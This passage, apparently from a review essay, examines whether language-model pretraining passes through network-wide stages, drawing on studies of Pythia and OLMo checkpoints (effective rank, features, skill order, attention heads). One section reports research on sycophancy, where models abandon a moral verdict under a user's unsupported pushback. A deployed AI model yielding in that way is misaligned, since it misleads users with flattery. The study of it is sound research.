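Induction heads are one component of a network, and their formation can change an average over tokens without changing much else. Measures that cover a whole layer, all the parameters, or predictions on ordinary text are a fairer test of the stage view. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 used such measures and reported between two and five phases. Several analysed the same Pythia checkpoints, so the phase boundaries found with different measures can be compared in the same model.

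### Collapse, expansion and compression

A model's internal states can spread over many directions or only a few. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured this spread by running 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint and recording the last layer's output at the final token of each text. The outputs form a cloud of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. The eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix are its variances along its principal directions. If p(i) is the share of the total variance along direction i, the effective rank is

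R = exp(−Σ p(i) × ln p(i)), summed over all directions i

When k directions have equal shares of the variance and the rest have none, the effective rank R is k. If a cloud has only three directions, with variances of 6, 3 and 1, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum in the exponent is 0.898, and the effective rank is 2.45. With variances of 98, 1 and 1, it would be 1.12. If the variances grew from 6, 3 and 1 to 24, 4.5 and 1.5, the effective rank would fall from 2.45 to 1.85 even though the cloud had become wider in every direction. A falling effective rank therefore means that the variance has become less even, which does not necessarily mean that the model has lost anything.

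Li and colleagues also fitted a power law to the eigenvalues, with the i-th largest proportional to i^(−α). A larger α means the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Both measures showed the same three phases in the OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and in Pythia models from 1 to 12 billion. The effective rank first collapsed during learning-rate warmup, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again. The loss fell almost steadily throughout. The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers, in smaller Pythia models, and with other sets of texts.

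The phases correspond to some changes in behaviour. At step 1,000, about 4 billion tokens into training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model still produced repetitive text unrelated to its context. Li and colleagues studied five Pythia models with at least a billion parameters. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to answers to TriviaQA quiz questions with predictions from the longest matching stretch of training text, which was usually five tokens or fewer. Agreement rose during the expansion and peaked near its end. Accuracy on TriviaQA then rose steeply, mostly during the compression. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved in both phases.

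This is fairly good evidence that the changes happened together, because the spread of states on web text and the accuracy of quiz answers could have changed at different times. The two measures are not fully independent, since the model computes its predictions from the last-layer states whose spread was measured. Scoring answers as right or wrong may also have made the rise in quiz accuracy look steeper than the underlying improvement.

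The model still depends on the weaker directions. Keeping only the ten strongest directions in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model reduced its accuracy on the science questions from 83.8 to 22.5 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Removing only those ten left its accuracy at 84.9 percent.

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues analysed a linear network trained to predict classes that stand in for tokens. Expansion followed by compression appeared when some classes were much more common than others and the network had fewer dimensions than classes. The network separates the common classes first. Rare classes later have to share directions with them, and because strong directions grow faster than weak ones, the variance becomes less even. The compression disappeared when the classes were equally common or the network had enough dimensions.

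Language models meet both conditions, so the explanation is plausible, although the authors describe their evidence as mainly correlational. It attributes the compression to a cause that affects the whole network, and it doesn't require a sharp boundary, since the effective rank can peak and begin to fall quite gradually.

Song and colleagues found the same pattern in a related measure they call the document dimension, the effective number of directions in which token states vary within one document. Their formula is 1/Σ p(i)², so three directions with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a dimension of 2.17. In the deeper half of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, this dimension dropped sharply early in training, recovered, and fell again late. The collapse and recovery therefore do not depend on one formula or on the last layer alone.

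### From word statistics to features

Another way to divide training is by the statistics that a model's predictions resemble. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen analysed 1,418 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. For about 78,000 words in natural sentences, they compared each model's log-probability for the word with estimates based on how often sequences of one to five words occurred in the training data. The correlation with single-word frequency peaked first, then that with two-word sequences, and so on up to five words.

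The same order appeared in small Mamba and RWKV models, which do not use a transformer's attention heads, so it probably comes from the prediction task and the text rather than from the architecture.

Michaelov and colleagues then predicted the models' log-probabilities from three quantities together: word frequency, five-word sequence counts, and how similar the word's meaning is to its context. They describe three phases: the weight on frequency rises to a peak, then it falls while the weight on five-word sequences rises, and finally both settle. At the peak of the first phase, the three quantities explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variance, depending on the model. The fit later worsened most in the largest Pythia models, presumably because their predictions reflected more complex patterns by then, but the three quantities always explained at least half the variance.

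The peaks for successive sequence lengths overlap, partly because the counts are correlated. If the scores for one-word and two-word sequences have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, and a model moves steadily from the first to the second, its predictions halfway through have a correlation of 0.89 with both. The two correlations peak at different times, although nothing changes quickly in between. The number of phases also depends on the choice of predictors, and giving each of the five lengths its own phase would produce five. So the study provides strong evidence that models learn in a common order, but much weaker evidence for boundaries between phases.

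Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, looked for the point at which a model begins to represent more than such statistics. They followed features, directions in the activations that often correspond to a recognisable pattern, such as plural nouns. To match features between checkpoints, they trained a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes all the checkpoints with one shared list:

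a(x, c) ≈ b(c) + Σ f(i, x) × d(i, c), summed over all features i

Here a(x, c) are the activations on token x at checkpoint c, and b(c) is a constant. Feature i responds to the token with strength f(i, x), which is the same at every checkpoint apart from a cutoff for weak responses, but the feature's direction d(i, c) can change. Training pushes the length of this direction towards zero at any checkpoint where the feature is missing, so the length shows how far the feature has developed.

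The researchers applied this method to a middle layer of the Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using 32 checkpoints of each. Some features that existed in the random starting network suddenly weakened and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. In the smaller model, the typical feature pointed in nearly perpendicular directions before and after that step, and turned only gradually afterward.

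Before features formed, both models' predictions already nearly matched the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs in the text. Ge and colleagues therefore divide training into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase. Their checkpoints near the boundary are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so the estimated step of the boundary could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction.

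The changes that followed look more like the overlap view, with some features appearing abruptly and others gradually. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features associated with induction appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, much later than induction heads formed. A likely reason is that a few heads provide a general way of copying, and the model then learns many narrower features that use it.

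More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which also used crosscoders on Pythia checkpoints, reports that detectors of particular tokens gave way to more abstract features, such as one for nouns derived from verbs, even after accuracy had levelled off. The second phase, which covers more than 99 percent of Pythia's training, thus contains a long series of changes with no obvious internal boundary.

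### An abrupt change before step 512

Song and colleagues report a still earlier boundary. For each layer, they plotted the document dimension against how far a document's average token state lies from that of other documents, relative to the variation within the document. Each text traces a path on this plot as it passes through the layers. These paths settled in the same small region in eight trained models from five families, but drifted away from it in most of the 156 untrained networks the researchers built.

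They then followed the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through 19 checkpoints. At step 256, almost none of the states in the deeper layers were in the region, but at step 512 the vast majority were. A smooth movement across the edge of a region can produce a jump like this, much as a pass mark can make gradual learning look sudden. A second measure is less open to this objection. Song and colleagues describe a path's movement from layer to layer as

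v(l+1) = α × v(l) + F(x(l)) + noise

where x(l) is the position on the plot after layer l, v(l) is the latest movement, and F is the average push at that position. The coefficient α (unrelated to the exponent above) measures how much of one layer's movement carries over into the next. It dropped between the same two checkpoints, from about 0.54 to about −0.04 according to a fit over the whole run.

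Both measures come from the same paths, so they are not fully independent. A third measure, the rate at which neighbouring paths converge, became positive after the change but did not jump. In the random starting network, 89 percent of the deep-layer states already lay inside the region, although the paths were only passing through it. The network therefore left the region and later returned to it.

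Song and colleagues interpret the change as a phase transition. Results from one model of one size cannot establish a phase transition in the physicist's sense, but the change does seem sharp, since most of it took place within a single doubling of training time. It also comes before most of the features that Ge and colleagues found appear. This is consistent with the network first reorganising how states pass through its layers and then adding content to them. But the two results come from different models, so this order is only a hypothesis.

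### Phases later in training

In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) studied three models with about 7 billion parameters, all trained on more than Pythia's 300 billion tokens: OLMo 2, an older OLMo model, and a Japanese-English model from the LLM-jp project. They used brain recordings from six people who had watched 8.3 hours of films and television dramas. The researchers gave each model written descriptions of the scenes and used a linear formula to predict brain activity from one layer's activations. They tracked the accuracy of this prediction alongside scores on question-answering benchmarks.

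Between about 1 and 10 billion tokens, the brain predictions and the benchmark scores improved sharply. From about 10 to 300 billion, the brain predictions worsened and the benchmark scores stagnated. After that, the benchmark scores rose sharply again and the brain predictions improved slightly. Nakagi and colleagues think the models first learned to follow the instructions in the questions and only in the last period learned to solve them. They call all three periods phase transitions, although the middle one covers a thirtyfold increase in training tokens.

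Two further results make a network-wide change more plausible. The pattern appeared only in languages the model had learned well, namely English for the OLMo models and both languages for LLM-jp. In OLMo 2, activations at different checkpoints were also very similar within each period and clearly different between periods. Such blocks of similar checkpoints are better evidence of stages than a turning point in one curve. The dates are approximate, though, because each model had only 18 to 28 checkpoints. The researchers also focused on the layers that changed most, which may make the boundaries look clearer than they are in the whole network. Of the three models, only LLM-jp has public checkpoints from before the first billion tokens, so the start of the first period cannot be seen in the other two.

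None of these studies repeated the training of a model above a billion parameters with different random seeds. The best evidence on recurrence comes from smaller models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to the original Pythia set, giving ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Benchmark accuracy and the linguistic information in the models' internal states began to improve around step 1,000. The linguistic information had mostly levelled off by step 10,000, while the models' individual answers continued to settle until the end of training. *PolyPythias* distinguishes an initial learning phase between steps 1,000 and 10,000 from a critical phase between steps 10,000 and 100,000, but is inconsistent about which brings most of the learning.

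For every model size, they also fitted a hidden Markov model, which uses statistics such as the overall size of the parameters to assign each checkpoint to one of five unobserved states. The order of the states was largely consistent across runs. In 48 of the 50 runs, the model passed through the states in one direction without returning to an earlier one. The two exceptions, both with 410 million parameters, had loss spikes and performed worse.

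The evidence for where the boundaries fall is less convincing. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, the last four states each lasted between 33,000 and 36,000 steps on average, which might happen if the procedure were dividing a steady drift into equal parts. The paper's text places the two middle changes between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but its results table puts their averages between about 18,000 and 73,000.

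Another way to look for late boundaries is to track how training examples affect a model. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each example moved a model's parameters towards their final values. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000. The share of examples that moved the parameters away from their final values stayed at about 1 percent or less until around step 70,000, then rose to between 8 and 10 percent near the end of training.

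Part of this decline follows from the measure, because the remaining distance shrinks as the run approaches its endpoint. The text that contributed most also shifted from literature early in the run to science and technology later. This shift was gradual and broadly similar across model sizes, so it shows a direction of change but no clear boundary between stages.

### The boundaries on one axis

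Pythia used 2.1 million tokens per step, so its steps can be converted to tokens. The table lists the reported boundaries and turning points. The first entry for effective rank assumes that the collapse ended when Pythia's warm-up did, near step 2,000 according to van der Wal and colleagues. Li and colleagues plot the start of the compression but don't give its step.

| Measure | Study | Models (parameters) | Boundary (step) | Boundary (billion tokens) |
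|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths through the layers | Song and colleagues | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 256–512 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Features | Ge and colleagues | Pythia, 160 million and 6.9 billion | about 1,000 | about 2 |
| Effective rank | Li and colleagues | Pythia, 1–12 billion | about 2,000; second not dated | about 4; second not dated |
| Word sequences | Michaelov and colleagues | Pythia, 14 million–12 billion | varies with size | varies with size |
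| Accuracy and linguistic information | van der Wal and colleagues | Pythia, 14–410 million | 1,000; 10,000; 100,000 | 2; 21; 210 |
| Parameter statistics | van der Wal and colleagues | Pythia, 160 million | 2,000; 18,000; 61,000; 100,000 | 4; 38; 128; 210 |
| Contribution of training examples | Nishida and colleagues | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 40,000; 70,000 | 84; 147 |
| Similarity to brain recordings | Nakagi and colleagues | OLMo 2, older OLMo, LLM-jp, about 7 billion | differs between models | 1; 10; 300 |

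In Pythia models above a billion parameters, the early boundaries fall between steps 256 and 2,000, which spans about three of the seventeen doublings in step count over the full run. Induction heads form in the same window. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the formation of features and the end of the collapse are about one doubling apart, a gap no larger than the checkpoint spacing can resolve. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the change in the paths comes two to three doublings before the end of the collapse, which is consistent with one broad boundary but not a sharp one.

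Such agreement would support the stage view if the measures could have changed separately and nothing outside the network set their timing, but neither condition clearly holds. Several of the measures describe the spread of the same internal states, and the learning rate was warming up during most of the window. Some clustering is also expected by chance. Three dates placed at random on the logarithmic axis would fall within three doublings of one another about 8 percent of the time, and more often if each date is the first change a study found.

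The boundary near step 1,000 roughly recurs across accounts with different numbers of phases, but the later boundaries do not. The later ones in the table range from step 10,000 to step 100,000 without a clear cluster, and the dated ones come from different measures in models of different sizes. The different phase counts would not matter much if the boundary in a two-phase account also appeared in the accounts with three or more.

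If measures changed at different points in one model's training, that would be a bigger problem for the stage view. Its supporters could answer that one reorganisation affects some measures sooner than others, but then the delays between measures should be similar across models. The available evidence suggests they are not. The word-sequence phases generally came earlier in larger Pythia models, while Aoyama and colleagues detected no effect of size on when induction heads begin to form. Their estimate does not rule out a moderate effect, so this is only mild evidence for separate transitions.

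Model families are also hard to compare because the number of training tokens may be the wrong measure of progress. Michaelov and colleagues found that it explained the timing of their phases no better than the number of steps. This problem doesn't arise when comparing Li and colleagues with Nakagi and colleagues, because both studied the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Nakagi and colleagues found that the dimensionality of its activations closely followed the accuracy of the brain predictions, rising in the first period and falling in the second. This could be the same expansion and compression that Li and colleagues saw, but without dates for theirs, it is impossible to tell whether the two measures changed direction at the same time.

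Li and colleagues also saw signs of further expansion and compression late in that model's run of about 4 trillion tokens. Nakagi and colleagues' last period begins at about 300 billion tokens, which is where Pythia's training stops. A sequence of two or three phases may therefore describe only the first part of a long run. If expansion and compression keep alternating, the number of phases will depend on how long developers train the model, and researchers will not be able to tell from a checkpoint's effective rank alone which cycle it belongs to.

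## The order in which large models acquire skills

Researchers can also look for stages by recording when a model acquires each skill. A skill's emergence time is the first checkpoint at which the model passes a chosen score on a task that tests the skill. If a large model passes through network-wide stages, many skills should emerge at about the same time, and the same groups of skills should emerge in the same order in other models. There is now good evidence that large models acquire skills in a shared order, but they could do so without passing through stages.

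### A common order across model families

For *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues wrote 91 short tasks and gave credit only for exactly correct answers. Of these, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural, naming a country's capital or translating a word. The other 38 are composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "running" and then capitalising it. The models come from Pythia, OLMo and an older project called LLM360, and have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The paper's text mentions nine models, but its main table has ten.

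For each pair of models, the researchers ranked the tasks by when accuracy first passed 80 percent, then computed Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d(i)² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of tasks and d(i) is the difference between the two ranks of task i. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0. The 45 pairs had correlations between 0.64 and 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came first. Changes between upper and lower case followed, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally a long tail of harder tasks. The order depended little on the training data. OLMo 3 and Crystal, an LLM360 model trained on a code-heavy mixture, had a correlation of 0.92.

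In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than either of its two components. In 19 it emerged before one component, and in 3 before both. If the three tasks emerged in random order without ties, the composite would come last in a third of cases, or about 25. Part of the excess may come from tasks that the models never learned, because a composite that never emerges cannot precede its components. About a third of the composites end with spelling the result backwards, which the models almost never managed. All three cases in which the composite came first involve giving a first letter. The scoring may explain some of these, since the first letter of a translation is a shorter answer than the whole translation.

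### Why the agreement depends on the threshold

The agreement was much weaker when Liu and colleagues defined emergence relative to each model's own best score. The mean correlation was 0.53 with the threshold at half of that score and 0.50 with the threshold at 80 percent. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the correlation was only about 0.08.

They suggest that a weak model can reach a relative threshold (half its own best score) early without being able to do the task, whereas a fixed threshold marks the point at which the underlying computation works. This is plausible, particularly because many of the tasks have only 10 to 30 questions. A model whose best score is two out of 20 reaches the relative threshold with its first correct answer, which may be luck. Every model reaches half its best score by the time it reaches its best score,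 so they cannot be right to suggest that a strong model may never meet the relative threshold.

Relative thresholds give a fairly consistent order when the models are similar. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 copies of a 12-layer GPT-2 model with different random seeds. They counted a linguistic skill as acquired when a model reached 90 percent of its final accuracy on it. Across the 64 tests the models learned, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.74. Liu and colleagues' three Pythia models also had correlations between 0.75 and 0.87 when the threshold was half of each model's best score. Relative thresholds therefore seem least reliable when models differ greatly in final ability, as Liu and colleagues' explanation predicts.

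However, fixed thresholds can exaggerate agreement. Liu and colleagues put all the tasks that a model never learned into a single tied group at the end of its ranking. Two models that fail the same tasks therefore agree about this whole group, whatever happens among the rest. Suppose that neither model learns a share q of the tasks, and that they learn the remaining tasks in completely unrelated orders. With many tasks, the expected correlation is then

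ρ = 3q / (3q + (1 − q)²)

This gives 0.48 if q is a fifth, 0.69 if it is a third, and 0.86 if it is a half. Some of the published agreement must therefore reflect which tasks are too hard, rather than when the models learn the others. A relative threshold removes most of this tied group by assigning a date to nearly every task, which would lower the correlation even if those dates were accurate. Repeating the analysis with only the tasks that both models learned would show how much agreement about timing remains.

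### One order with and without stages

Even a perfect rank correlation would not show that models learn in stages, because it discards the distances between emergence times. The table gives invented emergence times, in billions of tokens, for five skills in two models:

| Skill | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a string | 10 | 10 |
| Capitalise a word | 12 | 22 |
| Form a plural | 14 | 49 |
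| Translate a word | 200 | 108 |
| Solve a two-step sum | 240 | 240 |

Models A and B acquire the skills in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. Model A fits the stage view because its skills form two groups. Within each group, neighbouring skills differ by at most 20 percent in the number of tokens they take to learn, but learning to translate takes 14 times as many tokens as learning plurals. Model B fits the overlap view because each skill takes about 2.2 times as many tokens as the one before, so any boundary would be arbitrary.

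A low correlation does not rule out stages either. If a third model has the same two groups as model A but learns the skills within each group in reverse order, the squared rank differences add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/120, or 0.5. Both models still pass through the same two stages. Rank correlations between models therefore give almost no help in choosing between the stage view and the overlap view, although they are good evidence that training is not haphazard.

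A model can also learn several skills at once and still acquire them in a stable order. Evanson and colleagues divided their tests into those that the GPT-2 models learned early, midway through training, and late. In all three groups, scores on 95 percent of the tests began to improve within the first 300 steps. The consistent order came only from differences in how fast the skills improved.

### Whether the published times cluster

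Liu and colleagues did not test whether emergence times cluster, and their checkpoints are too far apart to show whether early skills do. About 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens are 50 billion tokens apart. At that spacing, both models in the table would appear to learn their first three skills at 50 billion tokens. The last two would appear at 200 and 250 billion in model A, and at 150 and 250 billion in model B. The evenly spaced model would also seem to have an early cluster, and the two models would look almost the same.

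Another of their results suggests that related skills may develop together. They predicted the learning curve of each composite task from the curves of tasks that the model represented similarly in its residual stream. These predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variance, depending on the model. Predictions from simple tasks alone had larger errors for every model, so composite tasks resembled one another more than they resembled simple ones. The result could reflect small groups of skills that share components, but it is weak evidence for them because most learning curves rise, and any two rising curves are correlated.

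The gaps between skills can also vary greatly from model to model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes how OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters learn to copy a label that recurs in a prompt, and to refrain from copying when every label has occurred only once. Both models could already copy at the earliest checkpoint examined, which was after 21 billion tokens for the smaller model and 42 billion for the larger. By then the larger model also refrained on most prompts, but the smaller one began to do so only between 315 and 839 billion tokens. The two skills could therefore pass for a single stage in the larger model, but in the smaller one the second took at least 15 times as many tokens to appear as the first.

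A model can also learn different uses of the same fact at different times. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested 230 facts in six formats, such as open and multiple-choice questions, across about 100 checkpoints of OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. If a model kept each fact in one shared store, then once it could produce a fact in one format, it should also produce it in every other format it had mastered. In 48 percent of the testable cases for the smaller model and 50 percent for the larger, the fact had not appeared in the other format by the expected checkpoint.

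This is direct evidence against close synchrony in large models, though the test is strict. A fact that emerges even one checkpoint late counts as a failure, so the failure rates do not show how far apart the emergence times are. Elhelo and colleagues also treat a format as mastered once the model can retrieve a quarter of the facts in it, so some of the late facts may have been hard to retrieve in that format. A stage that lasted hundreds of billions of tokens could still contain many such delays.

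A single date for when a skill emerges can be misleading, because it depends on the accuracy threshold and the test items. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 0 on a logical deduction test until step 10,000, 24 percent at step 50,000 and 50 percent at the end of training. A threshold of 20 percent would put emergence at or before step 50,000, while a threshold of 50 percent would put it near the end, around step 143,000. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 130 million parameters and tested them on five grammatical skills. The models generally reached 80 percent accuracy sooner on sentences whose key phrases had appeared word for word in the training text.

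Most large models also have only one published run, so two skills could emerge close together by chance. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten runs for each of five Pythia sizes up to 410 million parameters. The probability of the right answer to a prompt typically jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, but at different times in different runs. The jump came earlier on average in larger models, and never came in some runs of the smaller ones. These results are for single prompts, and averaging over many prompts would probably reduce the variation, which may be why Evanson and colleagues found a fairly stable order across seeds. Even so, a cluster of skills in one run of a large model would be weak evidence of a stage unless it recurred in other runs.

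### From frequency to position to the correct answer

A fixed order can also exist within a single task, as a model replaces one way of answering with another. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on choosing between two named things, such as whether France or Brazil has the larger area. France occurs about three times as often as Brazil in the OLMo 2 training data, so a model that picks the more common name will answer wrongly. A model that always picks the name listed first will change its answer when the researchers swap the names.

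At each checkpoint, Chan and colleagues fitted a formula to the model's choices:

log-odds of choosing the first name = c + a × log(n₁/n₂) + b × log(v₁/v₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are how many times the two names have occurred in training so far, and v₁ and v₂ are the true values, such as the two areas. Because every pair appears in both orders, the constant c captures any preference for a position. The researchers removed each term in turn and assumed that the term whose removal most reduced the formula's accuracy represented the model's main rule.

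They applied this to 26 checkpoints from each of four OLMo 2 models, with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. When comparing countries by area, all four relied on frequency at the earliest checkpoint and then on position. The two smaller models kept relying on position. The 13-billion-parameter model began to use the correct method at about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model at about 400 billion.

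Accuracy alone would have given the wrong date for the change to the correct method. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 68 percent of the time after 17 billion tokens, and again after 1 trillion. The frequency rule probably explains much of the early score, because countries that occur often in the text also tend to be large. The change to the correct method was gradual, taking nearly two doublings of training time in the largest model. That model's accuracy rose from 60 percent at 202 billion tokens to 73 percent at 403 billion and 82 percent at 697 billion, then fluctuated between 79 and 87 percent.

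To find out what determines these phases, Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with different amounts of artificial sentences stating correct comparisons. They ran each mixture with three seeds:

| Share of comparison sentences | Frequency rule | Position rule | Correct method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.01% | peaks at step 200 | lasts to the end | never appears |
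| 0.1% | peaks at step 200 | lasts briefly | from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | peaks at step 200 | absent | within the first 1,000 steps |

The 1 percent mixture also worked when the researchers left a fifth of the country pairs out of the artificial sentences and tested the model only on those pairs, so the model had not just memorised the answers. In another experiment, they selected text in which all countries appeared about equally often, which weakened the frequency phase. When they also balanced the artificial sentences, the phase nearly disappeared and the correct method emerged earliest. Selecting the text this way also changes its subject matter, which may explain part of the effect.

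These are phases in how a model answers one kind of question, and they depend heavily on the data. Adding one percent of extra sentences removed the position phase, so not every such network has to pass through it. The early reliance on frequency is more general. In the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the main rule for 15 of 18 question types after 9 billion tokens, much as overall predictions follow word frequency early in training.

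Later phases were less synchronised. After 5 trillion tokens, this model identified the larger country in both orders for 78 percent of pairs. When asked which of two universities had more students, it answered correctly in both orders for 53 percent of pairs and chose whichever university came first for another 37 percent. This checkpoint had therefore left the position phase for questions about countries, but only partly for questions about universities.

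### A behaviour without a settled phase

Some behaviours do not settle into a stable form during pretraining, so they cannot be dated to a particular point in it. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied how models give way to a user's opinion without new evidence. They used 741 checkpoints from 30 model series, including 504 from pretraining (including midtraining). Each test describes an action, gives the model a first verdict on whether it was morally acceptable, and adds a reply from the user. Huang and Cai measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark.

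The average effect developed differently across series. The 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model already showed the effect at its first public checkpoint, with no clear trend over the next 52. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the average effect rose from 0.24 at the end of main pretraining to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of midtraining, which introduced data containing instructions. Viewed alone, that rise would look like a boundary between stages.

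The pattern across the 240 test items was much less stable. Huang and Cai used one checkpoint to predict the items on which pressure would change the next checkpoint's answer, after accounting for answers that changed without pressure. Their score is 0 if the earlier checkpoint's pattern adds nothing to the prediction and 1 if it removes all the remaining error. In the pretraining series of OLMo, Apertus and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the median score for neighbouring checkpoints was 0.01 to 0.13. In later training of OLMo and another family, Tülu 3, the same measure gave 0.65 to 0.99, so it can detect a stable pattern.

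The K2-Horizon models were the exception, with median scores of 0.60 and 0.43 during midtraining. The OLMo 3 model was also stable late in midtraining, when one checkpoint predicted the next with a score of 0.90, but the score fell to 0.09 at the first checkpoint of the long-document training that followed. For most of these models, an emergence time for sycophancy would therefore describe only the average, while the items that produced it kept changing.

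## Whether the parts of a network change together

Test scores can show when a model acquires a skill, but not which parts of the network changed. A single head, layer or circuit can go through its own stages, doing one thing for a while and then quickly changing to do another. Such a change is part of a network-wide stage only if many other components change at about the same time.

### From one component to the whole network

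A short calculation shows how close together the changes must be. Suppose that every component goes through one S-shaped transition, and that the components differ only in the date of its midpoint. If we average their curves, the variances add up in log time:

V(network) = V(component) + V(dates)

V(component) measures how far a single component's transition spreads around its midpoint, and V(dates) is the variance of the midpoints. A logistic curve with scale s has V(component) = π²s²/3, so the scale of 0.2 used earlier gives a standard deviation of 0.36. If the midpoints have a standard deviation of 0.2, the network's transition is only 14 percent broader than a component's. If they have a standard deviation of 1, it is almost three times as broad, although each component changes just as sharply.

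This suggests a test of synchrony. Researchers choose the components and the measure in advance, date the main change in each component, and compare the spread of the dates with what independent timing would give. If n dates fell independently and evenly on a logarithmic axis, the probability that all of them lay within some window covering a share w of the axis would be

P = n × w^(n−1) − (n − 1) × w^n

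For a window of three of Pythia's seventeen doublings, P is the 8 percent given earlier if there are three components, but only about 1 in 28,000 if there are eight.

The assumption that changes are evenly spaced is too easy to reject, though, because networks change fastest early on and all their parts share one learning rate. Repeated runs offer a better comparison. If two functions appear at steps 1,000 and 1,100 in one run and at 2,000 and 2,200 in another, the steps within each run are 10 percent apart, but steps paired across runs differ by a factor of 1.8 or 2.2. Something specific to each run therefore shifts both steps, perhaps a common event or just faster training overall. The components compared should also not depend on one another, since an induction head, for example, can't form before the previous-token head it uses.

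No study appears to have run this test in full on a model with more than a billion parameters, and the repeated Pythia runs only go up to 410 million.

### Attention heads in a small model

The LLC of a whole network cannot date a change in one head. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore defined a version for one component, one type of data, or both. They hold all other parameters fixed and vary only those of the component. If V(t) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss on the chosen data stays within t of the checkpoint's loss, the refined LLC is

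λ = −log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)], as t approaches zero

If halving the tolerance cuts the volume to an eighth, λ is 3.

In the 3-million-parameter model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into five stages, the curves of the 16 attention heads were similar at first and then diverged. A clustering program given only the curves sorted the heads by function: heads that attend to the previous token, heads that attend to the current one, induction heads, and heads that mostly store common token sequences. Heads in the same group also had turning points at similar times, so heads with the same function seem to have changed most closely together.

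Even heads of the same type can differ. The two induction heads had almost the same refined LLC at the end of training, but when it was measured on computer code, it was clearly higher for one of them. Disabling each head in turn confirmed that that head mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. The two heads also began contributing to in-context learning at different times.

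Parts of a network can change at the same time but in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues measured the LLC of attention heads on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can produce only simple sequences. During the third stage, the LLC began to fall for the sequence-storing heads in the first layer and rose for heads in the second layer. Measuring only the whole network could hide these changes because they partly cancel out.

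The same group later drew its token maps of this model from susceptibilities, which Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define for a head C and a token y in context x as

χ = −Cov(φ(C), ℓ(x, y) − L)

Here φ(C) is the rise in average loss when a sampler perturbs the head's parameters, ℓ is the loss on the token, and L is the average loss. A negative value means that perturbations that raise the average loss raise the loss on this token even more, so the head helps to predict the token. In the 3-million-parameter model, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a single axis, along which all heads respond in the same direction, explained 98.8 percent of the variance at step 900 and 95.2 percent at the end of training. The share of variance that distinguishes the heads therefore grew fourfold, but only to 4.8 percent.

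Researchers have since applied the method to larger models. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) found 510 clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, and the clusters remained coherent in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports susceptibilities for a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers. These papers show that the method scales, but neither follows a large model through pretraining, so they don't show when the parts of such a model change.

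### Syntax in a masked model

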